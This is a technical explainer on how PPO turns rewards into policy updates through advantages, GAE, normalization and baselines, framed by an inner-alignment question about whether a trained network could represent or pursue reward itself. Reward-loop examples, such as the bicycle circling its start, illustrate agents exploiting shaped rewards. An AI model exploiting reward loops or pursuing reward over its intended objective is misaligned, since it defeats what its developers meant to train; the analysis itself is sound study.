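# Advantage normalization and baselines in PPO: does the policy ever learn the absolute level of return?

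## How PPO turns rewards into updates of the policy

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a neural network by trial and error, making actions that led to more reward more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI, 2017) introduced it and tested it on simulated robots and Atari video games. Developers now also use it on language models. PPO turns rewards into advantages before using them to update the network. An advantage estimates how much better an action did than expected. Common implementations then rescale the advantages so that each batch has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Both steps discard information, which raises the question of whether the network ever learns how much reward it gets in absolute terms.

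Two copies of a game differ only in their rewards. A round lasts ten steps, and on each step the player succeeds or fails. Copy A gives 1 point per success. Copy B gives 1,000 points per success, plus 500 points on every step whatever the player does. The screen shows the position and the number of steps left, but never the score. Good play is the same in both copies, and a player who averages 3 points a round in copy A would average 8,000 in copy B. If PPO trains one network on each copy, could the two networks differ in the information they hold about their scores?

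The question comes from inner alignment, the part of AI safety research that asks whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained to increase or some other goal that correlated with it. A network that pursued reward itself would presumably need some internal representation of reward. If absolute return never enters the training signal, such a representation has fewer possible sources, though researchers disagree about how much follows from this.

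### Policy, critic and advantage

The network that picks the actions is the policy, or actor. It maps an observation to a probability for each available action. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, builds three further quantities on the return:

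- the value V(s), the expected return from state s when the policy picks every action from there on;
- Q(s,a), the expected return from s when the first action is a and the policy picks the rest;
- the advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how good action a is compared with what the policy does in s on average.

Suppose a state has two actions with Q-values of 10 and 6, and the policy picks the first with probability 0.75. The state's value is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9, so the advantages are +1 and −3. If another state has Q-values of 110 and 106 and the policy uses the same probabilities, the value is 109 and the advantages are again +1 and −3.

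PPO does not know V(s), so it trains a second network, the critic, to estimate it. PPO uses the critic only during training, and the critic does not choose actions.

The simplest policy gradient method needs just one number per action, a credit. It raises the log-probability of every action the policy took, in proportion to that action's credit:

change in θ ∝ average over t of [ credit_t × ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

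The policy's weights are θ, π_θ(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in state s, and ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) is the direction of change in the weights that raises the log of that probability fastest. When an action's credit is negative, the update lowers its probability.

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz et al., 2015) lists several quantities that can serve as the credit, including the total reward of the episode, the reward that followed the action, that same reward minus a baseline, Q, and the advantage. A baseline is a number that may depend on the state but not on the action. Subtracting one doesn't change the expected gradient, which is the average update over all actions that could have been sampled. These choices differ in how noisy they are. The REINFORCE algorithm, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy,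 2025), uses the plain return, so it makes actions more likely after a positive return and less likely after a negative one. In copy B, nearly everything the policy did early in a round, including blunders, would get a credit in the thousands. Good moves would get slightly more than bad ones, and the difference would show only in an average over many rounds. The advantage is positive only when the action did better than the policy's own average, and using it gives almost the lowest possible variance (Schulman, Moritz et al., 2015).

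### One iteration, step by step

Each iteration starts by running several copies of the game in parallel under the current policy for a fixed number of steps. The program records each observation, action and reward, along with the probability the policy gave to the action. For Atari, Schulman and colleagues used eight copies and 128 steps per copy, so each batch held 1,024 steps.

Preprocessing can remove some information about reward before PPO uses it. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* documents that OpenAI's reference code replaces every Atari reward with its sign, so that 1 point and 1,000 points both become 1. This makes it easier to use one learning rate for games with very different scores (PPO's mean final score in the 2017 paper was 20.7 in Pong and 2,311,815 in Atlantis). In copy B, where the bonus raises the reward to 1,500 for success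 and 500 for failure, both rewards would become 1 and the policy would have no difference to learn from. For simulated robots, the code instead divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum, without subtracting a mean. The rest of the walk-through assumes that PPO receives raw rewards.

Next the critic estimates the value of every state in the batch, and the program computes a one-step error for each action:

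δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The temporal-difference error is the reward plus the critic's discounted value estimate for the new state, minus its estimate for the state before the action. One example is a success on the first step of a round, with the discount factor γ set to 1 for simplicity and a critic whose value estimates for its game are accurate.

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's value before the step, V(s_t) | 3 | 8,000 |
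| Reward, r_t | 1 | 1,500 |
| Critic's value after the step, V(s_{t+1}) | 2.5 | 7,000 |
| One-step error, δ_t | 0.5 | 500 |

The bonus has gone. The critic in copy B expected it, so it cancels, and the only remaining difference is the factor of 1,000.

A single δ_t is a poor guide when an action pays off late or when the critic is wrong about the next state. PPO therefore uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of the 2015 paper, which adds up the later errors with shrinking weights:

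Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + … = Σ_k (γλ)^k δ_{t+k}

The hat marks an estimate. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. With λ = 0, only the first error counts, so the estimate has little noise but is biased if the critic is wrong. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and leave the observed return minus V(s_t), which is noisy but does not depend on the critic being right. The 2017 paper used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so an error ten steps later has a weight of about 0.54 and one fifty steps later about 0.05. Where a recorded segment stops in the middle of a game, the critic's value for the last state replaces the rewards not yet received.

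At this point the program sets the critic's training target, y_t = Â_t + V(s_t). Adding V(s_t) restores the value estimate that was subtracted to compute Â_t. If only the first error counted, the target for the step in the table would be 3.5 in copy A and 8,500 in copy B. The critic therefore keeps learning returns in the game's own points, including the bonus.

The reference code normalizes the advantages before using them to update the policy. It shuffles the batch, splits it into minibatches, and within each minibatch subtracts the mean of the advantages and divides by their standard deviation. This is batch normalization of advantages, which is unrelated to the network layer of the same name. The 2017 paper doesn't include this step, and Stable-Baselines3's *PPO*, the documentation page of a widely used library, lists it among the changes "not documented by OpenAI". The step is now routine,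 and the example configuration in NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to training language models, turns it on.

Suppose a minibatch holds four actions with advantages 6, 2, −1 and −3. Their mean is 1, and subtracting it gives 5, 1, −2 and −4. The standard deviation is the square root of (25 + 1 + 4 + 16)/4 = 11.5, or about 3.39. Dividing by it gives 1.47, 0.29, −0.59 and −1.18. Advantages of 6,000, 2,000, −1,000 and −3,000, as in copy B, would give the same four results. An action's normalized advantage also depends on the other actions in the minibatch, so the first action would get a different value if it were grouped with others. Normalization fails with only one action, because its advantage minus the mean is zero and there is no spread to divide by. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* therefore does not allow normalization with a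 batch size of one.

The last step is the update itself. PPO reuses each batch several times (three passes for Atari, ten for the main robot benchmark), and with the simple rule above this often leads to destructively large changes. So the algorithm tracks how far each action's probability has moved since the batch was collected, as the ratio ρ_t = π_θ(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t), and maximizes a clipped objective:

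L(θ) = average over t of min( ρ_t Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t )

With ε = 0.2, the clip function leaves ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 unchanged and moves any other ratio to the nearer limit. Every ratio starts at 1. The first action in the example has a normalized advantage of 1.47, so its term grows as the action becomes more likely, reaches 1.77 at a ratio of 1.2, and then stays constant. The last action has a normalized advantage of −1.18, so its term rises to −0.94 as the ratio falls to 0.8 and then stays constant too. Because the formula takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping removes the gradient only when a ratio has passed a limit in the direction the advantage favors. If updates for other actions lower the first action's ratio to 0.7, the unclipped term applies and the gradient still raises the action's probability.

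The clip matters a great deal for stability. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured a score of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clip or penalty. The clip has little bearing on what the policy can learn about reward, because its limits apply to probability ratios, which are not in units of reward, and only the sign of the advantage determines which limit applies. At the start of each iteration, while the ratios are still 1, the gradient is exactly that of the simple policy-gradient rule with the normalized advantage as the credit. The clipped formula is still standard, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it, with GAE and a learned critic, to describe PPO.

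### Which numbers reach the policy

The rewards affect the policy's loss only through the normalized advantages. The loss also contains the probability ratios and, in many setups, an entropy bonus that encourages the policy to keep its choices somewhat random. Only the critic's loss, which is the squared difference between V(s_t) and the target y_t, uses returns measured in the game's own points.

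In the ideal case, the policy and critic are separate networks with separate optimizers, the critic is accurate throughout, and training on both copies of the game starts from the same weights with the same random numbers. The advantages in copy B are then always 1,000 times those in copy A. Normalization makes them equal, so the two policies go through identical updates and end up as the same network. That network cannot encode whether an average round yields 3 points or 8,000.

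In real training, a new critic's value estimates don't yet include the bonus. Until the critic learns to predict values around 8,000, its errors affect the advantages.

The architecture can give the absolute level of return a more direct way to influence the policy. In the reference code for Atari, the policy and critic share most of their layers and differ only in the final output. The critic's loss therefore also changes the layers the policy uses, and directly pushes them to represent returns in points. For the robot tasks, the code uses two separate networks. NVIDIA's library for language models also makes the critic a separate model with its own loss.

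The critic can affect the policy's updates even when the two are separate networks. According to ICLR Blog Track, the reference code caps the length of the gradient at 0.5, measured over both networks together. Large critic errors in copy B would therefore shrink the policy's gradient, though the cap does not change its direction. Adam, the optimizer, partly undoes this shrinking because it divides by the recent size of the gradients.

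### What could be lost, and what "encode" means

"Absolute return" covers three things that a training signal can lose separately. The level of return is how high the expected return from a state is, not how the actions there compare. The two states above had levels of 9 and 109 but the same advantages. The zero point is the reward that counts as neither gain nor loss, and it moves when a constant is added to every reward, as with copy B's bonus. The units are the scale of reward, which changes when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number.

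A policy might represent that one position is more promising than another without representing how many points either is worth or where zero lies. An unmarked thermometer is similar, since its column is higher on warm days but nobody could read degrees from it or find the freezing point. The identical networks of the ideal case could work this way. The argument is consistent with their distinguishing promising positions from hopeless ones, even though they cannot distinguish 3 points from 8,000.

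Saying that a policy "encodes" information can mean that the information is decodable from its network or that the network uses it. Information is decodable if a separate model can read it from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to an action. The network uses the information if altering it inside the network changes the actions. In the ten-step game, the screen shows the number of steps left, and expected return falls as the steps run out. If the policy's activations represent the number of steps left, a separate model could predict a good part of the return from them, even if the policy never learned anything about return as such. To find out whether the policy uses the number of steps left, an experimenter would have to change those activations, hold the others fixed, and see whether the policy's actions change. The actions may well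 not change if the best move is the same with nine steps left as with two.

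## What subtracting a baseline removes

In copy B of the ten-step game, the bonus canceled when PPO subtracted the critic's estimate. Even without the subtraction, the policy would not have learned about the bonus on average, because the level of return drops out of the expected gradient with or without a baseline. Subtracting a baseline removes the level only from the updates that an algorithm computes from a limited number of sampled actions.

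### Why the level cancels on average

Take a single state s and let each action's credit be its full Q(s,a), with nothing subtracted. The policy picks action a with probability π(a|s), so the expected update at s is

g(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) = Σ_a Q(s,a) ∇π(a|s)

The second form follows because ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π, and the probability in front cancels the division. Now subtract a baseline b(s) from every Q(s,a). This takes the following amount away from the expected update:

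Σ_a b(s) ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇Σ_a π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The baseline is the same for every action, so it can be moved outside the sum. That leaves the sum of the gradients of the action probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Any change to the weights that makes some actions more likely makes the others less likely by the same total, so credit that all actions share cancels out in the sum.

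The value V(s) also depends on the state alone, and Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a). The same step therefore gives

g(s) = V(s) ∇1 + Σ_a A(s,a) ∇π(a|s) = Σ_a A(s,a) ∇π(a|s)

In the expected policy gradient, V(s) is multiplied by zero even before an algorithm subtracts a baseline. Using plain returns therefore gives the same expected gradient as using advantages. This holds for every weight in the policy network, including those in the hidden layers.

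The argument dates to Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, which proved it and named the REINFORCE algorithm. The "OR" in the acronym stands for "offset reinforcement", meaning the reward minus a baseline. The theorem requires only that, for fixed weights and input, the baseline not depend on the output the network chose. Williams credited the practice of subtracting a prediction to Richard Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis, which called it reinforcement comparison. The prediction is commonly a running average of past rewards.

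The proof also assumes that the actions come from the policy being updated, which is true in PPO only at the start of each iteration. After that, the probability ratios correct for the policy's changes, and without clipping the sum is still zero. Clipping breaks the cancellation because it drops some actions from the sum, and the remaining terms need not add up to zero. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that when an algorithm clips or truncates the ratios, adding a constant to every reward can change the expected update. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, restore the cancellation for language models. At each token, they subtract the average of the score ∇log π under the policy that generated the text, so that the scores average to zero again. In PPO, the effect of clipping on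 the cancellation should be small when the critic is good, because the clipped terms contain advantages and only the critic's remaining error can affect the update in this way.

### Two states a hundred points apart

Two actions return 101 and 100 in state H, and 1 and 0 in state L. The policy picks each action with probability 0.5 in both states. It computes these probabilities from two logits, the network's raw outputs, and a higher logit makes an action more likely. When both probabilities are 0.5, an update raises the sampled action's logit by half that action's credit and lowers the other logit by the same amount.

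| Push on the better action's logit | State H | State L |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline, policy samples the better action | +50.5 | +0.5 |
| No baseline, policy samples the worse action | −50 | 0 |
| No baseline, average | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Baseline V(s), policy samples the better action | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Baseline V(s), policy samples the worse action | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The average updates in H and L are the same, as the proof requires. But a single raw sample in H raises the chosen action's logit by 50 or 50.5, whichever action it was, so the direction of the update depends on chance and its size depends on the level of return. The change to the better action's logit averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 50.25, and it would take about 40,000 samples to bring the standard error down to the size of the average. In L, one sample is enough. Subtracting the value, which is 100.5 in H and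 0.5 in L, leaves a credit of +0.5 for the better action and −0.5 for the worse one. Every sample then moves the policy in the right direction by the same amount, and the updates in H and L are identical.

In *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) treated the baseline as a control variate, a standard statistical device for estimating an average with less noise by subtracting a quantity that fluctuates along with the samples and has a known average. They showed that a baseline b adds variance equal to the average squared score times (b − b*)², compared with the best baseline b*. In H the best baseline is 100.5 and the squared score for the better action's logit is 0.25, so using no baseline adds 0.25 × 100.5², or about 2,525. The square root of that is 50.25, which is the full standard deviation of the raw updates,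 so the level of return accounts for all of their noise.

The value is not always the baseline that minimizes variance, though. Greensmith and colleagues had shown this before *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) called the value the variance-minimizing choice. With two actions, the optimal baseline weights each action's return by the probability of the *other* action. In the earlier state with Q-values of 10 and 6, where the policy picks the first action with probability 0.75, the value is 9, but the lowest-variance baseline is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. With a baseline of 7, every sample pushes the better action's logit by 0.75. With 9, the push is either 0.25 or 2.25, though it still averages 0.75. The two baselines coincide in H and L only because the policy there is uniform.

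### What still gets through

Suppose the game opens with two doors, one leading to H and the other to L. The doors give no reward, the policy picks each half the time, and there is no discounting. The opening state has a value of 50.5, so the door to H has an advantage of +50 and the door to L has −50. These advantages come entirely from the 100-point difference between H and L, which has no effect on the policy's updates inside either state.

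The one-step error, r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), shows how this happens. Subtracting the baseline removes the value of the state the policy was in but keeps the value of the state it reached. An action therefore gets credit for leading somewhere better, even if the reward comes much later. With an accurate critic, an action gets this credit at the step where the prospects change. If the doors opened onto long corridors, choosing a door would still get credit, but walking down the corridor would not.

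The policy update depends only on differences in return between outcomes that an action can influence. If a coin flip decided which of the two states a round began in, no action would be responsible for the gap between their returns, and with an accurate critic the gap would not appear in any advantage. The policy would then get no information about which state was worth more.

The example so far assumes an accurate critic, but the critic is inaccurate early in training. Suppose the credit is the observed return minus the critic's estimate (GAE with λ = 1), before any normalization. A new critic that estimates the value of H as 0 leaves credits of 101 and 100, the same as with no baseline. When its estimate has risen to 90, the credits are 11 and 10. If it overshoots to 110, they are −9 and −10, and the update makes whichever action was sampled less likely. Each of these estimates is still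 a valid baseline, so the expected push on the better action stays at 0.25. The absolute level of return adds noise to the updates, and that noise shrinks as the critic learns.

With a smaller λ, a wrong critic can also change the expected gradient, because the credit then includes the critic's estimate of the next state, and which state comes next depends on the action. Suppose the critic has learned that L is worth 0.5 but still puts H at 60.5. The one-step credits of the two doors then differ by 60 points when they should differ by 100. Errors bias the average update only where they differ between the states that different actions lead to. Greensmith and colleagues show that a value function that is off by a constant adds no bias, since the constant is the same for every action and cancels as in the proof.

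PPO's advantage normalization subtracts the mean of each minibatch, which removes the error shared by all its states. If the critic underestimates one state's value by more than the others, the excess error remains in that state's advantages. Until the critic corrects this, the policy's updates in that state partly reflect its absolute level of return.

### Equal variance, different outcomes

Williams had reason to doubt that the level is harmless given enough data, even if it affects only the noise. The theorem applied equally to every baseline and gave no basis for choosing one, yet in experiments the choice could change the outcome of learning as well as its speed. The simplest case is a unit with two possible outputs whose rewards are both positive. With a baseline of zero, whichever output the unit produces becomes more likely. The probabilities then follow a biased random walk, which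 can end with the unit permanently producing the worse output. With any baseline between the two rewards (between 100 and 101 in state H), every sample moves the unit toward the better output.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed, by holding variance fixed, that variance alone could not explain such differences. The variance of the updates is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at b*, so b* + ε and b* − ε give equal variance. They also give the same expected gradient, but the lower baseline leaves more positive credit in the updates.

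Their main test was a three-armed bandit, a problem with one state and three actions ("arms"), here with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Training started from a poor policy that picked the best arm about 0.6% of the time and the worst about 88%. The algorithm was natural policy gradient, which differs from the ordinary kind by rescaling each update. For this type of policy, it divides the push on the sampled action by that action's probability, so rare actions cause very large updates. The researchers ran 15 training runs with each baseline:

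| Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|
| b* − 0.5 | Policies quickly settled on a single arm, in some runs the 0.7 arm |
| b* (lowest variance) | Some runs still ended on the 0.7 arm |
| b* + 0.5 | All runs reached the best arm, sometimes slowly |
| Value of the current policy | All runs reached the best arm, sometimes slowly |

Chung and colleagues call the policy's behavior under a low baseline "committal". Most credits are positive, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat its recent actions, good or bad, and soon stops trying others. A high baseline makes most credits negative, so the policy keeps moving away from its recent actions. They also found that the value usually lies above b* as training progresses, as 9 lay above 7 in the earlier example. This gap increases variance, but it protects the policy from committing too early.

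They proved several of these effects. In a two-armed bandit with rewards 1 and 0, any fixed negative baseline gives natural policy gradient a positive probability of choosing the worse arm forever. With a baseline of −1, which turns the rewards into credits of 2 and 1, between 5% and 22% of 100 runs ended on the worse arm, depending on the step size. For baselines b* + ε, this risk appears when ε is below −1, and the policy converges to the better arm when ε is between −1 and 1. The two rewards also differ by 1, so in this problem a leftover level can prevent convergence to the better arm once it exceeds the difference the policy is supposed to learn. They also proved that in a three-armed bandit, the lowest-variance baseline can lead to a suboptimal policy with positive probability, while a baseline between the best and second-best rewards reaches the optimum with probability 1 despite its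 higher variance.

The damage depends on a feedback loop between sampling and updating. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which the algorithm never takes the expected step, each actual update changes which actions the policy samples next, and small differences build up until training takes a different course. Chung and colleagues broke the loop by drawing actions from a separate distribution that still gave every arm enough samples. When they corrected for the difference with importance ratios, natural policy gradient converged to the optimum for any bounded baseline.

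Their theorems concern bandits, but they saw the same pattern in a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms, averaged over 50 runs. Goals with rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 were in the two rooms next to the start, and a goal with a reward of 1 was in the farthest room. With a baseline of b* − 1, the policy got stuck and reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines led to higher returns and kept the policy more random, though it never fully settled on the best route. The experiment used exact Q-values, so critic error did not affect the results.

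Why does the value work so well as a baseline? Two of the same researchers returned to this question with others in Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, again for natural policy gradient. Lower variance could not be the answer there. Because the algorithm divides by the sampled action's probability, the variance contains a term r(a)²/π(a) for each action without a baseline, and (r(a) − V)²/π(a) with one. As the policy settles on one action, the probabilities of the others approach zero, and the variance grows without limit in both cases. (This is particular to the natural gradient. In state H, under the ordinary gradient, the baseline did reduce the variance, and by a great deal.)

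Their explanation is that the value baseline makes the updates less aggressive. Suppose the policy keeps sampling the same suboptimal action. Without a baseline, the action gets its full reward as credit each time, so its logit grows in proportion to the number of samples t. The combined probability of all other actions then falls exponentially, fast enough to leave a positive chance that the policy never tries another action again. With the value as baseline, the credit shrinks as the action comes to dominate, because the value approaches that action's reward. The logit then grows no faster than the logarithm of t, and the probability of trying something else falls no faster than 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, which guarantees that the policy will eventually sample another action.

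If the policy in state H has drifted to picking the worse action 99% of the time, V is 100.01. Without a baseline, each of those picks gets a credit of 100, which reinforces the mistake. With V subtracted, the worse action gets −0.01, and the better one gets +0.99 whenever the policy picks it.

Mei and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient with the value baseline converges to the best policy with probability 1, and that the shortfall in expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. They extended the result to problems with many states, assuming that training starts in every state with some positive probability. Convergence can still take a very long time. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the policy started with a 0.88 probability of choosing the second-best action, whose expected reward was about 0.95. It kept favoring that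 action for roughly eight million updates before moving to the best action, whose expected reward was about 0.97.

Neither set of theorems covers PPO directly. PPO starts each iteration from the ordinary gradient, for which Chung and colleagues proved eventual convergence in the two-armed case. In their experiments, however, a negative baseline could still keep the policy near the worse arm for a long time. PPO's clip also limits how strongly one batch can commit the policy to an action. PPO's baseline is a learned estimate, whereas the convergence proof by Mei and colleagues uses the true state values and leaves estimated baselines as an open question. A critic that still underestimates a state gives positive credit to both good and bad actions, as the low baselines did in the bandit experiments. The level of return could therefore influence which actions a PPO policy settles on early in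 training, even though it contributes nothing to the expected gradient.

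## When the zero point of reward still matters

Adding the same constant to every reward moves the zero point without changing the differences between rewards. It also makes the critic's estimates wrong in every state. If the task never ends, the advantages return to their old values as the critic learns the new returns. If the policy can end the task, the constant can change which action is best, and advantages computed with an accurate critic will reflect that change.

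### A constant bonus in a task that never ends

Take a task with no last step, an accurate critic, and the settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. Now add a constant c to every reward. The critic still predicts the old values, so every one-step error δ_t rises by c. GAE adds these errors up with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ = 0.9405 per step. With k steps left in the recorded segment, the advantage therefore rises by

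c × (1 + γλ + … + (γλ)^{k−1}) = c × (1 − (γλ)^k) / (1 − γλ)

The shift is c/(1 − γλ), or about 16.8c, far from the segment's end, 7.7c with ten steps left, and c on the last step. In a segment of 128 steps, the first 80 get at least 95% of the full shift, so subtracting the minibatch mean removes most of it. The steps near the end are left with advantages that are too low. This error depends on when recording stopped, which is unrelated to the action the policy picked, so it adds noise without biasing the expected gradient.

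Every state's value is now higher by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) = 100c, and the critic gradually learns this increase. When its estimates have risen by u in every state, the shift in each δ is c + γu − u = c − 0.01u. This shift falls to c/2 at u = 50c and to zero at u = 100c, when the advantages return to their original values. A critic that fitted its targets perfectly would close about 17% of the remaining gap between its estimates and the new values per iteration, leaving about 16% of the original gap after ten iterations.

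In theory, then, the constant disturbs training only temporarily, but the effect is worse with real critics. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) added 100 to every reward in 15 simulated robot tasks and trained PPO on each for 3 million steps, with ten runs per task. In some tasks the robot returned to its starting position after a fall or when the policy chose to reset, but rewards continued afterwards, so a reset was just another step. The researchers subtracted the 100 before scoring. PPO's improvement over a random policy shrank in all 15 tasks, by 9% to 99%, with a median of 38%.

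They explain that the value of a state has two parts. One is the same in every state and equals the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. The other differs between states, and only that part helps to improve the policy. Adding 100 to each reward raises the common part by 10,000. In the five walking tasks with automatic resets, PPO had earned about 4 to 8 points a step without the bonus, so typical values were in the hundreds, while a 1% error at the new level is 100 points. The error would cancel if it were the same in every state, but a neural network's errors vary.

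To deal with this, *Reward Centering* (Naik et al., 2024) proposes subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from every reward, which leaves the critic little to learn of the part of the value that all states share. With centering, the algorithms that Wan and colleagues tested were no longer sensitive to the offset, and PPO improved by an average of 8.5% even on the original robot rewards. Subtracting one number repairs the damage without changing which policy is best, so the trouble must lie in how well the critic learns large values.

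### Advantages as shaped rewards

An older theorem establishes which other additions to the reward are harmless in this way. Reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide learning, easily goes wrong. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give an example in which a bicycle loses 1 point per move and gets 3 extra points for each move toward the goal. A move forward then gives +2 and a move back −1, so riding back and forth gains 1 point per round trip, forever. The same problem occurred in a 1998 experiment, where a simulated bicycle learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

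Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that avoids such loops. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add its discounted change to each reward:

r̃(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The shaped reward then has the same optimal policies as the original. The agent still earns a bonus for moving toward the goal if Φ is higher there, but loses it by moving away. The proof subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the optimal Q-values, then rearranges the result into the same equation for the shaped reward. The same step works for any policy. Its Q-values and state values all fall by Φ(s), so the advantage doesn't change.

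The theorem requires either a discount below 1 or an end state that every policy is certain to reach and where the potential is zero. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the task, adding anything other than potential shaping to the reward may lead to a worse policy. Rescaling the reward by a positive factor is always safe. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential shaping remains the only safe addition even given certain kinds of knowledge about how actions lead from state to state.

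The constant bonus c is potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, because γΦ − Φ = c. Shaping subtracts Φ from each state's value, so values rise by c/(1 − γ), which is 100c at γ = 0.99, as before.

The early disturbance is also consistent with a result about reward shaping. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner given shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no such rewards but starts with Q-values adjusted by the potential. The same algebra applies to PPO's critic. Adding c to every reward changes the advantages exactly as lowering the critic's initial estimates by 100c would, so a bonus of 1 point per step is equivalent to starting with a critic that underestimates every state by 100 points. Until the critic recovers, PPO has the kind of low baseline that made policies commit too early in the bandit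 experiments, except for the part of the error that subtracting the minibatch mean removes.

The GAE paper by Schulman and colleagues interprets the advantage estimate as reward shaping. If the critic serves as the potential, Φ = V, the shaped reward r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) is the one-step error δ_t. GAE is then the sum of these shaped rewards under a steeper discount, γλ instead of γ. When the critic is accurate, every state in the shaped task has a value of zero under the current policy. PPO effectively trains the policy on this shaped task. In the game with two doors, the +50 advantage of the door to H becomes the reward for picking it.

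### Actions that end the episode

The zero point of reward matters when the policy can affect how long an episode lasts. Suppose a policy chooses once, at the start, between continuing and quitting. Continuing gives a reward of −1 per step for ten steps, while quitting gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode after one step. Continuing returns −10, so quitting is better. Now add 2 to every reward. Continuing returns 10, but quitting returns only 2 because it receives the bonus once. Continuing is now better, as it is for any bonus above 10/9, or about 1.11 points per step.

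Neither the critic nor normalization prevents this. If the policy picks each option half the time and there is no discounting, the starting state is worth −5 before the bonus and 6 after it. The bonus changes the advantage of quitting from +5 to −4 and the advantage of continuing from −5 to +4. In a minibatch with one of each, the normalized advantages are +1 for quitting and −1 for continuing before the bonus, and the signs swap after it.

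The one-step error shows why. For an ordinary action, a rise in the level appears in both V(s_{t+1}) and V(s_t) and mostly cancels. An action that ends the episode has no next state, so its advantage is

A(s, quit) = r_quit − V(s)

Here no next-state value offsets V(s), so its level affects how the actions compare. The bonus in copy B of the ten-step game canceled only because the player could not end a round early.

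Viewed as potential-based shaping, a constant bonus breaks the rule that end states must have zero potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that shaping adds γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0) to the return of an episode that ends in state s_N after N steps. The policy can't change the starting potential, but it affects where and when the episode ends. In his counterexample, one exit gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Shaping makes the worse exit look better for any discount factor above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends restores the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

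With a discount factor of 0.99, adding a constant bonus c to every step is equivalent to potential-based shaping with a potential of −100c in every state, including end states. But potential-based shaping requires end states to have zero potential, so the final step's bonus would have to be 100c instead of c. The larger final bonus would make up for the later bonuses the policy loses by ending the episode. Without it, a positive constant rewards long episodes and a negative one rewards short ones.

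The usual advice on reward preprocessing reflects this. *DeepRLHacks*, one attendee's notes on a 2017 talk by John Schulman, the lead author of PPO, recommends scaling rewards without shifting them, because a shift "Affects agent's will to live", meaning that it changes how much the policy gains by keeping the episode going. PPO's reference code also scales rewards without shifting them for robot tasks. Subtracting the mean of the advantages is much safer, because it takes the same constant from every advantage once, after the comparison with V(s). A constant subtracted from every reward adds up over the steps, so long episodes lose more than short ones.

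The zero point of reward can have a strong effect in adversarial imitation learning, where a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from an expert rather than the policy, and the algorithm turns D into a reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that one common formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive and so rewards every extra step. Another, log D, is always negative and so favors ending early. In the paper's smallest example, the expert walks from a first state to a second and then to the goal. With rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48 for those two steps and γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.77. Taking the first step, going back, and then walking the full route returns 1.06, even though the step back earns nothing.

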